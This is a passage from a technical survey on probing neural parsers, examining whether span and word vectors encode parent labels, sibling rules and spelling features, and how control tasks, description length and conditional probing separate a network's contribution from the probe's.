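The 43.3% baseline uses only the child's label, whereas the vector depends on the whole sentence. The 49-point difference therefore includes everything that can be inferred about the parent from the words themselves. For example, "a meal" follows a verb, which suggests a VP, and "The flight" starts the sentence, which suggests an S. Hall and colleagues had already found that a few words at the edges of a span can provide most of the benefit of parent annotation. A classifier given the child's label and those words would probably do far better than 43.3%, but Gaddy and colleagues do not report one.

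Chang and Rafferty used a baseline of this kind, the most frequent label for each word. Their directly trained LSTMs suggest a second comparison to test whether "little is missing". One could train a complete parser encoder from the start to predict parent labels. If it also reached about 92%, the frozen vectors would contain nearly everything about the parent that such a network can learn from the treebank. If it reached 97%, the original parser would have discarded or never computed a good deal of that information. Scarce data can make this comparison misleading. Chang and Rafferty's directly trained LSTMs did worse than the probes on the translation LSTMs, probably because they had only about 160,000 words to learn from.

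### Only real constituents

The sentence "The flight includes a meal" has 15 spans, and only four of them are constituents with phrase labels. Gaddy and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on such constituents, not on other spans such as "flight includes". This is reasonable for a comparison with grammar rules, since a rule also relates one constituent to another. But information about the surrounding tree is most useful to a parser while it is still determining which spans are constituents.

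The probe is therefore weak evidence on whether the LSTM resolves conflicts between overlapping phrases. The parser variant that chose each span independently is better evidence, because 94.5% of its outputs were valid trees even though no search enforced this.

A harder probe could take any span and predict the label of the smallest constituent that contains it. For "flight includes", the label would be S. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a similar task, in which a classifier chooses among 28 labels for the lowest phrase that contains two given words. For "luxury" and "maker" in one phrase, the label is NP. The classifier does not need constituent boundaries as input.

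### Vectors that overlap

The formula for span vectors gives the probe another advantage. The vector for "a meal" contains the LSTM's outputs at positions 3 and 5, while the vector for its parent, "includes a meal", contains those at positions 2 and 5. Both therefore depend on **f**₅ and **b**₅. In fact, the parent's vector is the exact sum of the vectors for its parts:

**r**₂₅ = **r**₂₃ + **r**₃₅

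Adding the two vectors on the right cancels the outputs at the shared positions. So the vector for "includes a meal" differs from the vector for "a meal" only by the vector for "includes". If that vector is small, a classifier receives nearly the same input for parent and child.

The parser was trained to read the label VP from **r**₂₅. Training also shaped the outputs at position 5 to serve every span that ends there, including the NP, the VP and the S. The probe may succeed partly because the child's vector contains pieces of the parent's, which would happen even if nothing about the parent affected how the parser labels the child.

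Phrases that share no boundary with their parent would help to separate these explanations. In "She gave him a book", the VP "gave him a book" runs from position 1 to position 5, and its child "him" runs from 2 to 3. If the probe were nearly as accurate for such middle phrases as for those at the start or end of their parent, overlap would explain little of its success. Gaddy and colleagues report only the overall accuracy.

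Where the information comes from doesn't affect the claim that it is available, but it does matter for the proposed explanation, in which the LSTM makes decisions about some phrases and uses them to inform its decisions about others.

### A parent label is less than a rule

"A meal" has a VP as its parent in "includes a meal", "includes a meal on Sundays" and "offers passengers a meal", but the rules for these VPs are different. They are VP → V NP, VP → V NP PP and VP → V NP NP, respectively. A rule specifies which siblings a phrase has and in what order they come, so a probe can predict the parent label correctly in all three cases without distinguishing the rules.

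In *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing*, Cui, Yang and Zhang (2021) examined siblings in the trees produced by a span parser built on BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. The parser's F1 on the Penn Treebank was 95.76, but it fell to 80.28 when they scored sequences of three neighbouring siblings, such as a past-tense verb, an NP and a PP under the same parent. On dialogue, F1 for these sequences was 57.47. They concluded that even a strong encoder does not easily capture how constituents depend on each other.

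Part of this fall is expected because one mistake makes a whole sequence of three wrong. If each constituent were right with probability 0.9576, independently of the others, all three would be right about 88% of the time. In dialogue, where the parser's ordinary F1 was 86.30, the same calculation gives about 64%. This effect accounts for roughly half of the fall on newspaper text and three quarters on dialogue. These are rough estimates because F1 is not a probability and many sequences include word categories, which parsers usually get right. The rest of the fall could occur because the vectors lack sibling information or because the scorer fails to use it, and we can't tell which from the parser's output.

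Cui and colleagues also trained the encoder to predict such sequences and to learn which labels can occur inside them. F1 rose by 0.20 points on the Penn Treebank and by about three points on average on other kinds of text. The ordinary parser had evidently not learned, or at least not used, all the useful information about siblings.

Gaddy and colleagues claim that the parser learns "much of the same information" that grammars once provided, not that it recovers a whole grammar. The parent experiment tests whether one kind of information is available. The parser that chose spans independently also supports them, since its F1 was as high as with the tree constraint. It matched the best comparable parsers of its time despite whatever its vectors lacked about siblings and order. These results support the claim that rules were unnecessary for a high F1 on the Penn Treebank, but they do not establish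 that the vectors contain the rules.

### Probes for siblings and whole rules

A sibling probe would need only a small change to the original experiment. A classifier would use the frozen vector for "a meal" to predict the categories of the phrase's left sibling (V) and right sibling (none). The baseline should be given the words on either side of the phrase, because "includes" alone is nearly enough to predict V. Middle phrases would again be the most informative, because they have siblings on both sides.

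A probe for whole rules would take the parent's vector and predict the full sequence of labels directly below it, such as V NP for "includes a meal". The test should require it to distinguish rules that have the same parts in a different order. Cui and colleagues built a similar network, which takes a span vector and chooses among 841 sequences of siblings, but they trained the encoder along with it. Training the same network on the frozen encoder of an ordinary parser would make it a probe.

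Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained a classifier to predict one whole rule, the sequence of constituents directly below S, from a single vector for the entire sentence. For "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared", the correct sequence is an adverb phrase, an NP, a VP and the full stop. The classifier chose among 20 equally common classes, 19 for the most frequent sequences and one for all the rest, and was trained on 100,000 sentences.

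| Source of the sentence vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guessing the same class) | 5.0% |
| Average of the word vectors | 68.1% |
| LSTM with random weights | 76.3% |
| LSTM trained to translate into French | 81.6% |
| LSTM trained to write out parse trees | 89.4% |

The average of the word vectors contains no information about word order, yet it was enough for 68.1% accuracy. The words in a sentence, even without their order, evidently reveal a lot about its top rule. Questions, for example, often contain "how" or "what" along with an auxiliary verb.

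The LSTM trained on parse trees is the closest of these to a parser. It scored 89.4%, but Conneau and colleagues consider this probably an artifact, so it isn't strong evidence that the LSTM's vectors contain whole rules. An automatic parser produced the answer key, and when one of the researchers checked 200 sentences by hand, only 84% of the answers were right. The LSTM had learned from trees produced by the same parser, so it could score above 84% only by reproducing some of that parser's mistakes. The probe also covers only the most common rules at the top of the tree, where sequences are short and the choice is limited.

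### Compatibility when the sentence is ambiguous

Grammars also indicate which labels go together when a sentence has several possible trees. A probe trained on the treebank's one correct tree per sentence cannot test for this, because the treebank doesn't record how probable the other trees are.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, got around the problem by using a PCFG as the source of the correct answers. They estimated the grammar from the Penn Treebank, generated artificial text from it, and trained transformers to fill in missing words in that text. For any sentence, the inside-outside algorithm computes how probable each constituent is under the grammar. It multiplies two quantities:

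μ(*A*, *i*, *j*) = α(*A*, *i*, *j*) × β(*A*, *i*, *j*)

The inside probability α is the probability that a phrase with label *A* consists of exactly the words from *i* to *j*. The outside probability β is the probability of the rest of the sentence around such a phrase. Dividing their product, μ, by the probability of the whole sentence gives the share of that probability that comes from trees containing this constituent.

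The probe predicted this share for a span's most probable label from the transformer's vectors for the span's first and last words. On treebank sentences, using a 12-layer transformer, the predictions of a probe with one small hidden layer had a correlation with the true values of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. For a linear probe, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.51. The vectors thus contain graded information about how likely a phrase is, even though the transformers never received any trees.

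But each of these probabilities concerns only one span. In the earlier example with three analyses, the child's label is X with probability 0.4 and the parent's label is Q with probability 0.6. A network could represent both numbers correctly without representing that X never occurs under Q. A probe could test for this by predicting, from the vectors of two spans, the probability that both labels occur in the same tree. The baseline would be the product of the two separate probabilities, which is 0.24 here, while the correct answer is zero. Zhao and colleagues' artificial text would suit such a test because the grammar that generated it determines the exact answer for every pair.

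## What does a high probe score show?

The probe for parent labels was right 92.3% of the time, so a parser's span vectors contain information about parents. But the sentence contained that information before the parser processed it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this observation to prove that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. Real probes are imperfect, and researchers have developed several ways to separate the network's contribution to a score from the probe's.

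### The sentence already contains the answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the parent label, *H*(*T*), is the average number of bits it takes to communicate the label to someone who has no other information. The conditional entropy, *H*(*T* | *R*), is the number it takes when that person already has the vector *R*. The mutual information is the difference:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

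If four parent labels were equally common, *H*(*T*) would be 2 bits. A vector that always narrowed the four to two equally likely labels would supply 1 bit.

According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation can increase mutual information. Let *X* be a sentence with one phrase marked, and let *f* be the encoder that computes the phrase's vector. Then

*I*(*T*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *f*(*X*))

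Now suppose that no two marked phrases ever have exactly the same vector. Some function *f*⁻¹ can then recover the sentence and the phrase from the vector, and the inequality applies to that calculation too:

*I*(*T*; *f*(*X*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; *f*⁻¹(*f*(*X*))) = *I*(*T*; *X*)

Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so the vector contains exactly as much information about the parent as the sentence does.

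Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT. They consider the assumption mild because two vectors of hundreds of decimal numbers will almost never be identical, though they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to a parser's LSTM, and even to an LSTM with random weights.

The uncertainty that a probe leaves about the label is an upper limit on *H*(*T* | *R*), so a better probe gives a better estimate of the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. But a perfect probe would arrive at *I*(*T*; *X*), which depends on the language and not on the encoder, so it would score the same on a good parser, a bad one and an untrained one. On this view, the 92.3% figure is only a minimum for how well anyone could predict parents from English sentences.

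Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its category. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In Basque, where the categories have an entropy of 3.17 bits, the probe left 0.29 bits unresolved with fastText but 0.36 with BERT, which would mean that BERT's vectors contained less information. They got the same impossible result, by small margins, in five more of the eleven languages. They blame the training data, which was too limited for a probe to learn to extract everything in BERT's vectors. The amount of information in a vector can therefore differ from the amount a probe extracts, and they conclude that probing research should concentrate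 on how easy the information is to extract.

### Information that a probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to define ease of extraction. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, yet it is useless to an enemy without the key. The definition therefore includes the limits of whoever receives the message. Let *V* be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is what the best probe *q* in that family leaves:

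*H*_V(*T* | *R*) = min over *q* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *q*(*T* | *R*)

The usable information, or V-information, is

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*)

where *H*_V(*T*) is the uncertainty when the probe receives no vector. If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information again. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, decrypting a message increases its usable information.

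A network can do something similar with a sentence. Suppose a phrase's parent is VP when exactly one of two clue words is present and S otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. An input that marks each clue word as present (1) or absent (0) determines the parent completely, so it contains one bit of information about the parent. But a linear probe weighs the two numbers separately, and the best it can do is give VP and S a probability of one half each, so the input has no usable information for that probe. If a network computes a number that is 1 when exactly one clue word is present and 0 otherwise, the same kind of probe can use the whole bit.

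Under this definition, a probe score always depends on which family of probes the researcher chooses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require the probes to be simple functions, because the success of a very complex function mostly shows that the data contained the answer. They also count a representation as learned only if the same kind of simple function fails on the network's input.

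The parent-label probe has the same form as the parser's own label scorer, a network with one hidden layer, which is a better reason for choosing it than simplicity. Its score therefore indicates how much the parser's scorer could learn about parents from these vectors with different weights. However, it is unknown whether the same scorer would fail on the parser's input, and the probe could have learned a good deal from the treebank by itself.

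### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn without any help from grammar. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "flight" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing the word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

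They used vectors from the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model that reads in both directions, and compared several probes:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags and more than 21 points higher on random ones. Its score of 97.3% on real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe of that size can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe made this mistake because it found separate clues for plurals and for proper nouns and combined them itself.

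For dependency trees, the random rule attached every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with 1,000 hidden units found the real heads 92.3% of the time and the random ones 93.0%.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly. The ideal probe for the control task is a lookup table of the training words, and knowing a language also involves a lot of memorizing. A more practical problem is that the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. By Hewitt and Liang's figures, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer,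 65.2% with the second and 75.7% with an untrained LSTM. Selectivity is thus a sound way to choose between probes for one set of vectors, but when it is used to compare sets of vectors, it also reflects how easy it is to identify the word.

### Untrained encoders

Another control keeps the real labels and randomizes the encoder. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this is equivalent in theory to randomizing the labels, but a comparison with an untrained encoder shows more directly what training added.

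In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) froze an LSTM with random weights and trained a probe to predict supertags from its outputs. A supertag is one of 1,327 categories that specify how a word combines with its neighbours. A sentence's supertags nearly determine its tree.

| Source of the prediction | All probe training data | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
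| The word's most frequent supertag | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| LSTM language model | 93.1% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the data, an untrained encoder came within eight points of the best trained one. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder fell below the simple word table, while the language model lost only nine points.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that an untrained LSTM's outputs preserve information about neighbouring words, so a probe given enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which supertag. To test this, they trained probes to identify nearby words. The probes did worse on every trained LSTM than on the untrained ones, so the language model's advantage in supertagging did not come from preserving those words better.

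### The cost of learning the labels

The gap between trained and untrained encoders depends on how many examples the probe is trained on. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure that covers a range of training-set sizes.

Imagine that a sender has the vectors and their labels and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. With *K* possible labels and a first block of *t*₁ examples, the total length is

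*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their vectors)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability from the probe that both trained on the first *i* blocks. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one to which it gave 1/8 costs three.

Take 1,000 phrases with eight possible labels. The first 100 labels cost log₂ 8 = 3 bits each. The sender then transmits 300 labels with a probe trained on 100 examples, and the last 600 with a probe trained on 400. With invented costs per label for two encoders, the totals are:

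| | First 100 | Next 300 | Last 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 × 1 = 300 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 900 bits |
| Encoder B | 100 × 3 = 300 | 300 × 2.5 = 750 | 600 × 1.5 = 900 | 1,950 bits |

Even if both probes were equally accurate after training on all 1,000 examples, encoder B would need more than twice as many bits, because the probe takes longer to learn from B's vectors.

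Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random tags on ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors ignore context. A large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took more bits to transmit (302,000, compared with 173,000 for the real ones).

They also had probes predict the label of a given constituent. The last column below comes from a second code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights as well, with no more precision than they need:

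| ELMo vectors | Accuracy | Bits, sent in blocks | Bits, including weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words without context | 75.9% | 1,149,000 | 1,181,000 |
| Untrained first layer | 77.6% | 1,081,000 | 877,000 |
| Trained first layer | 86.4% | 570,000 | 603,000 |

The trained layer does much better than the others under both codes, and Voita and Titov emphasize how closely the two codes' results match. The results match less closely for the untrained layer, which saves 6% of the bits compared with words alone under one code and 26% under the other. The ranking of the encoders therefore seems more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

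### What a vector adds to a baseline

None of these measures shows whether a vector contains anything beyond some simpler source, such as the words next to a phrase. *Conditional probing* (2021), by John Hewitt and colleagues, explains why it can mislead to train one probe on the vector and another on the simpler source, then subtract their scores. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, so identifying it takes two bits. If the simpler source, or baseline *B*, supplies one bit and the vector supplies the other, the difference is zero, even though the vector contains a bit that the baseline lacks.

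Conditional probing instead gives the baseline to both probes. One receives *B* with a row of zeros in place of the vector, and the other receives *B* with the real vector. The difference estimates

*I*_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = *H*_V(*T* | *B*) − *H*_V(*T* | *B*, *R*)

In the example, the first probe leaves one bit unresolved and the second none, so the result is one bit.

The method would help interpret the strange result for Basque, where BERT's vectors left 0.07 bits more uncertainty about word categories than fastText's. That comparison used separate probes, so it doesn't show that BERT had nothing to add. A probe given both vectors could ignore BERT's, so apart from training error it should do at least as well as one given fastText's alone, and any improvement would be BERT's contribution. A conditional result still depends on the choice of baseline, because a clue that the baseline omits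 is attributed to the vector if the vector contains it.

### Predicting the vector from the features

Accuracies for different properties are hard to compare. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% (averaged over the classes). These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that the vectors are mostly about speakers.

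Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. A linear regression receives features that people can interpret and predicts the network's vector. Its score is the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − *R*² = (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation of the vectors)

Shen and colleagues then leave out one group of features, fit the regression again and see how much UV rises. If UV were 0.60 with all the features and 0.64 without the syntactic ones, syntax would explain 4% of the total variation beyond what the other features explain. In wav2vec2, leaving out the sounds raised UV more than leaving out the speaker did, though the two accuracies might suggest the reverse.

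For BERT, the lexical features were a word's fastText vector. The syntactic features were the word's category, dependency label, depth in the tree and position in the sentence, along with the depth of the whole tree and the sentence length. Leaving out either group raised UV in every layer, and leaving out the lexical group raised it more. This counts against the suspicion that probes find syntax in BERT only because particular words tend to have particular categories, since the syntactic features would then add nothing once the regression had the words.

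Two details weaken the result. The syntactic group includes the word's position, which is part of BERT's input, so some of that group's contribution may have little to do with syntax trees. The lexical group also has an advantage, because its fastText vector has 100 numbers and can explain more variation for that reason alone. When Shen and colleagues compressed the vector to 25 numbers in a test on wav2vec2, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size.

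Explained variance doesn't measure importance either, because a network's output could depend on a small difference between vectors and be unaffected by a large one.

### Present but unreadable, readable but not computed

These safeguards all concern probes that succeed, but *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) examines one that failed. Shalev Merin gave language models arithmetic word problems and used a probe to try to read one digit of the question from the vector at the end of the prompt. A standard linear probe was right 12% to 27% of the time in four models, compared with 10% for guessing, which would normally suggest that the digit was absent from the vector.

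To check, Shalev Merin made ten copies of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each, so that what remained could only be an effect of the digit. A probe trained on these differences identified the digit in kinds of questions it had not been trained on, with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the models and at least 92% in the fourth. The original vectors had therefore contained the digit, but its effect was small compared with the differences between questions. More data helped the standard probe only partly, with the best one reaching 52% after 45,000 training questions.

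The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says it is inappropriate to use a low probe score to infer that information is absent.

Success with the same method is ambiguous because the vectors also contained clear traces of a number in an irrelevant sentence and of a colour word. If everything in the question leaves a trace, a probe that predicts the sum of two numbers may be adding them up itself. Shalev Merin therefore compared such a probe with one that received exact codes of the two digits and could only combine them linearly. In Ouro-1.4B, a transformer that runs its layers several times, the probe on the vectors predicted the last digit of an intermediate sum 21 points better than this baseline, so the model must have combined the numbers in some way.

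That doesn't mean it had added them. Just before another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the answer to a small addition or subtraction, a probe could read both the sum and the difference of the two digits from the model's vector almost perfectly. Probes could also read four random functions of the digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. The vector identified the pair of digits so well that a probe could learn any function of the pair, much as a perfect probe could learn any function of a sentence.

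### Testing the parent-label probe

The parent-label probe's only baseline was the lookup table, at 43.3%. Each of the safeguards would add a different comparison.

A control task would need a random rule that the scorer could memorize. Most longer phrases occur only once, so the rule would have to use something that recurs, such as a phrase's own label and the word before it. For example, it might randomly assign the parent PP to every NP after "includes". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks similarly, assigning random labels according to a vector's position in a text because its probes were likely to exploit position. If the scorer learned the random parents nearly as well as the real ones, a probe could reach 92.3% by identifying the label and the preceding word and memorizing which parent goes with each pair. A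 much lower score on the random parents would mean that the vectors make real parents easier to learn than arbitrary ones.

The same paper has a second control, which shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position and would suit parents well. For the parser, one would shuffle parents among phrases with the same label and preceding word, so the scorer could learn only what those two clues predict on average. Any gap between this score and 92.3% would come from other information in the vectors.

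The untrained baseline would give the parser's sentence LSTM random weights and retrain the scorer. In their version, Voita and Titov kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above, which isolates the effect of learning to use context. The amount of data matters because, with 20 constituents per sentence, the roughly 40,000 training sentences of the Penn Treebank would supply 800,000 examples, enough for a probe to memorize many combinations of words. If the untrained encoder scored close to 92.3% with all the examples and close to 43.3% with 1% of them, while the trained parser's score hardly changed, training would have made parents much easier to extract. If the two encoders scored similarly with both amounts of data, the parser's training would have contributed little. Even if the trained parser scored higher, the overlap between a phrase's vector and its parent's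 could explain the difference.

Measuring description length would require a small change to the scorer, because the margin loss produces scores, not probabilities. One could then compare the number of bits needed to transmit parent labels with the number needed for the phrases' own labels, each relative to its entropy. Training the parser to predict a phrase's own label made that label easy to extract. If parent labels compressed almost as well, they would be nearly as accessible, but if they compressed much less, the scorer would have had to do more to extract them.

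Conditional probing would test whether the words around a phrase explain the score. It would compare a baseline probe, which uses only the phrase's label and the words at its edges, with a probe that also uses the vector. In "She put the book on the table", the phrase "on the table" belongs to the VP, because "put" requires a place. In "She liked the book on the table", it most naturally belongs to the NP. The label and edge words are the same in both sentences, so the baseline probe must give the same answer for both. If adding the vector improved the predictions, the vector would contain information from further away. If it didn't, a parser could still do without grammar rules for parents, but this would be because the nearby words suffice, as Hall and colleagues' results suggested, and not because the LSTM had learned which phrases go together.

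An encoding probe would predict the span vector from the phrase's label, the words at its edges, its length and its parent label, then predict it again without the parent label. A rise in unexplained variance would mean that phrases with different parents have systematically different vectors even when the other features are the same. No rise would suggest that the other features already predict the parent label, or that the difference is too small to detect. The fairest comparison would be with the rise from leaving out the phrase's own label, which is encoded in about as many numbers as the parent label.

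Finally, the hard cases call for minimal pairs. If the probe predicted VP for "on the table" after both "put" and "liked", the parser's vectors could still differ in what they encode about the parent. To test this, one could collect many such pairs, subtract each pair's average from its two vectors, and check whether the remaining difference predicts the parent for verbs not in the probe's training data. Even then, the probe might be detecting a trace of the verb. "She put the cup from Spain on the shelf" and "She liked the cup from Spain on the shelf" would help to check for this, because "from Spain" belongs to the cup in both. A trace of the verb could change the probe's prediction for "from Spain" too, whereas information about the parent should not.

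## Do word vectors contain what hand-built lexicons listed?

Instead of a lexicon, the span parser has only two vectors for each word, one specific to the word and one computed from its characters. Gaddy and colleagues tested whether these vectors replace the lexicon. They first changed the parser's word input, then probed the character vectors for the Berkeley parser's spelling features.

### Characters or tags

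For the first test, they trained otherwise identical parsers on different word inputs. The tags came from a separate program, the Stanford tagger.

| Word input | Development F1 |
|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 91.44 |
| Word vectors and predicted tags | 92.09 |
| Word vectors and character vectors | 92.22 |
| Word vectors, character vectors and predicted tags | 92.24 |
| Character vectors only (slightly larger LSTM) | 92.24 |

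Adding tags to word vectors raised F1 by 0.65 points, and adding characters instead raised it by 0.78. Adding both raised it by only 0.80, whereas the gain might have been about 1.4 if tags and characters supplied entirely different information. Tags therefore add almost nothing once the parser has characters. The character vectors don't necessarily contain the tags, though, because the sentence LSTM also receives the neighbouring words and could combine them with the spelling to infer a word's category.

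The same pattern appeared with a different encoder. Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, replaced the sentence LSTM with a transformer. F1 was 92.20 with word vectors alone, 93.15 with tags added and 93.40 with a character LSTM instead of the tags. The character LSTM alone gave 93.61. They also tried a much cruder spelling vector, which joins one vector for each of the word's first eight and last eight letters. Even this scored 93.35 by itself, so the beginnings and endings of words helped the parser more than the tagger's output did. Across nine other languages, characters alone averaged 88.38 on the development sets, and adding word vectors made no real difference (88.32).

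Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Is POS Tagging Necessary or Even Helpful for Neural Dependency Parsing?*, tried the same inputs in a dependency parser. These are labeled attachment scores on development data for English and for one of their two Chinese treebanks:

| Word input | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted tags only | 87.79 | 75.94 |
| Word vectors only | 93.42 | 85.30 |
| Character vectors only | 93.34 | 84.42 |
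| Words and tags | 93.92 | 85.94 |
| Words and characters | 93.97 | 86.09 |
| Words, characters and tags | 93.88 | 86.17 |

Characters again helped slightly more than tags, and adding tags to characters brought no further gain in English and only a tiny one in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues suggest that characters reveal word endings, which carry much of the same information as tags. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese words have hardly any such endings. In Chinese, shared characters probably help by connecting rare words to familiar ones with related meanings.

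### Twenty-five spelling features

For the second test, Gaddy and colleagues froze the character LSTM of their trained parser and computed a vector for every distinct word in the Penn Treebank. They trained a small network on 80% of the words to predict 25 yes-or-no features from the Berkeley parser, such as whether a word contains a digit or ends in *-ing*, and tested it on the other 20%. The network predicted each feature with at least 99.7% accuracy.

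Some of these features are so rare that always answering "no" is also right more than 99% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of that baseline's errors that the probe removes:

error reduction = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (100 − baseline accuracy)

| Feature | Baseline | Probe | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 56.95% | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Ends in *-s* | 82.65% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
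| Contains punctuation | 79.04% | 99.75% | 98.8% |
| Ends in *-est* | 99.63% | 99.98% | 95% |
| Ends in *-ity* | 99.30% | 99.94% | 91% |
| Ends in *-ble* | 99.30% | 99.90% | 86% |
| Only punctuation | 99.93% | 99.98% | 71% |

The last four rows show the only features with a baseline above 99%. For 18 of the 25 features, the probe removed at least 98% of the errors. The weakest results depend on very few words. Out of 10,000 words, only 70 end in *-ble*, and the probe would misjudge 10 words. Only seven consist entirely of punctuation, and it would misjudge two.

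The probe is nearly perfect, but every one of these features, such as whether "recovered" ends in *-ed*, can be computed from a word's spelling, which the character LSTM receives as input. The experiment shows that the LSTM's vectors retain this information, but not that the LSTM learned during training which features matter for parsing. An untrained character LSTM might do nearly as well.

To help tell the difference, one could also train the probe to predict a feature that should be useless to a parser, such as whether a word's third letter is a vowel. If the probe predicted this as accurately as *-ed*, that would suggest that the vectors preserve most of the spelling, whether or not it is useful. If it did much worse on the third letter, training would have favoured the kind of feature that people once chose by hand.

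A lexicon also recorded what a feature indicated, for example that new words ending in *-ed* are usually past-tense verbs. The 25-feature probe does not test for this. A probe for the tags would test for it, because many words can have several tags and only the sentence determines which is right.

### Which categories a parser keeps apart

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, trained such a probe on dependency parsers for 11 languages from different families. The treebanks came from Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages in a common format with 17 word categories. The researchers froze each trained parser, replaced its final part with a small classifier, and trained the classifier to predict tags. They used only one pass through the training data to limit how much the classifier could learn by itself.

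Averaged over the languages, the classifier was right for 87.7% of words, while ordinary taggers with a similar encoder reached 94.1%. To check the method, the researchers also froze the taggers and gave them new classifiers, which reached 93.7%. The short training therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, and most of the parsers' lower score reflects information that their vectors lack or make hard to extract.

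The shortfall was very uneven. The scores below are F1 for each category over all 11 treebanks:

| Category | Tagger | Frozen parser |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Verb | 94.8 | 94.1 |
| Adjective | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| Pronoun | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Proper noun | 90.2 | 57.5 |

Proper nouns occur in much the same positions as common nouns, so distinguishing "London" from "city" does little to help a parser. Nouns and verbs behave differently, and the parsers' vectors distinguished them almost as well as the taggers' did. This pattern is better evidence of learning than the spelling probe, since the vectors seem to preserve the distinctions that matter for syntax and blur one that a hand-built lexicon would have listed anyway. However, the parsers started from word vectors pretrained on other text, which probably already contained some information about categories. Without an untrained parser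 for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 87.7% came from learning to parse.

### One form, several cases

Many languages mark a noun's role in the sentence by its case, as English does with "he" and "him", but one form often serves for several cases. In the Russian sentence "Maša čitaet pis'mo" (Masha reads a letter), *pis'mo* is the object and has accusative case. In "Na stole ležit pis'mo" (There's a letter on the table), the same form is the subject and has nominative case, so the spelling alone doesn't determine the case.

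In *What do character-level models learn about morphology?* (2018), Vania, Grivas and Lopez measured how much this matters. They trained dependency parsers for 12 languages with different word inputs. One parser, which they call the oracle, received each word's dictionary form and its correct grammatical features from the treebank. For "chases", these would be *chase*, third person, singular and present tense. All the parsers also received the correct tags, so the comparison concerns only information beyond the tag. The labeled attachment scores on test data were:

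| Language | Word vectors | Character LSTM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 80.8 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Turkish | 61.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 |
| Czech | 89.3 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| English | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| German | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.5 |
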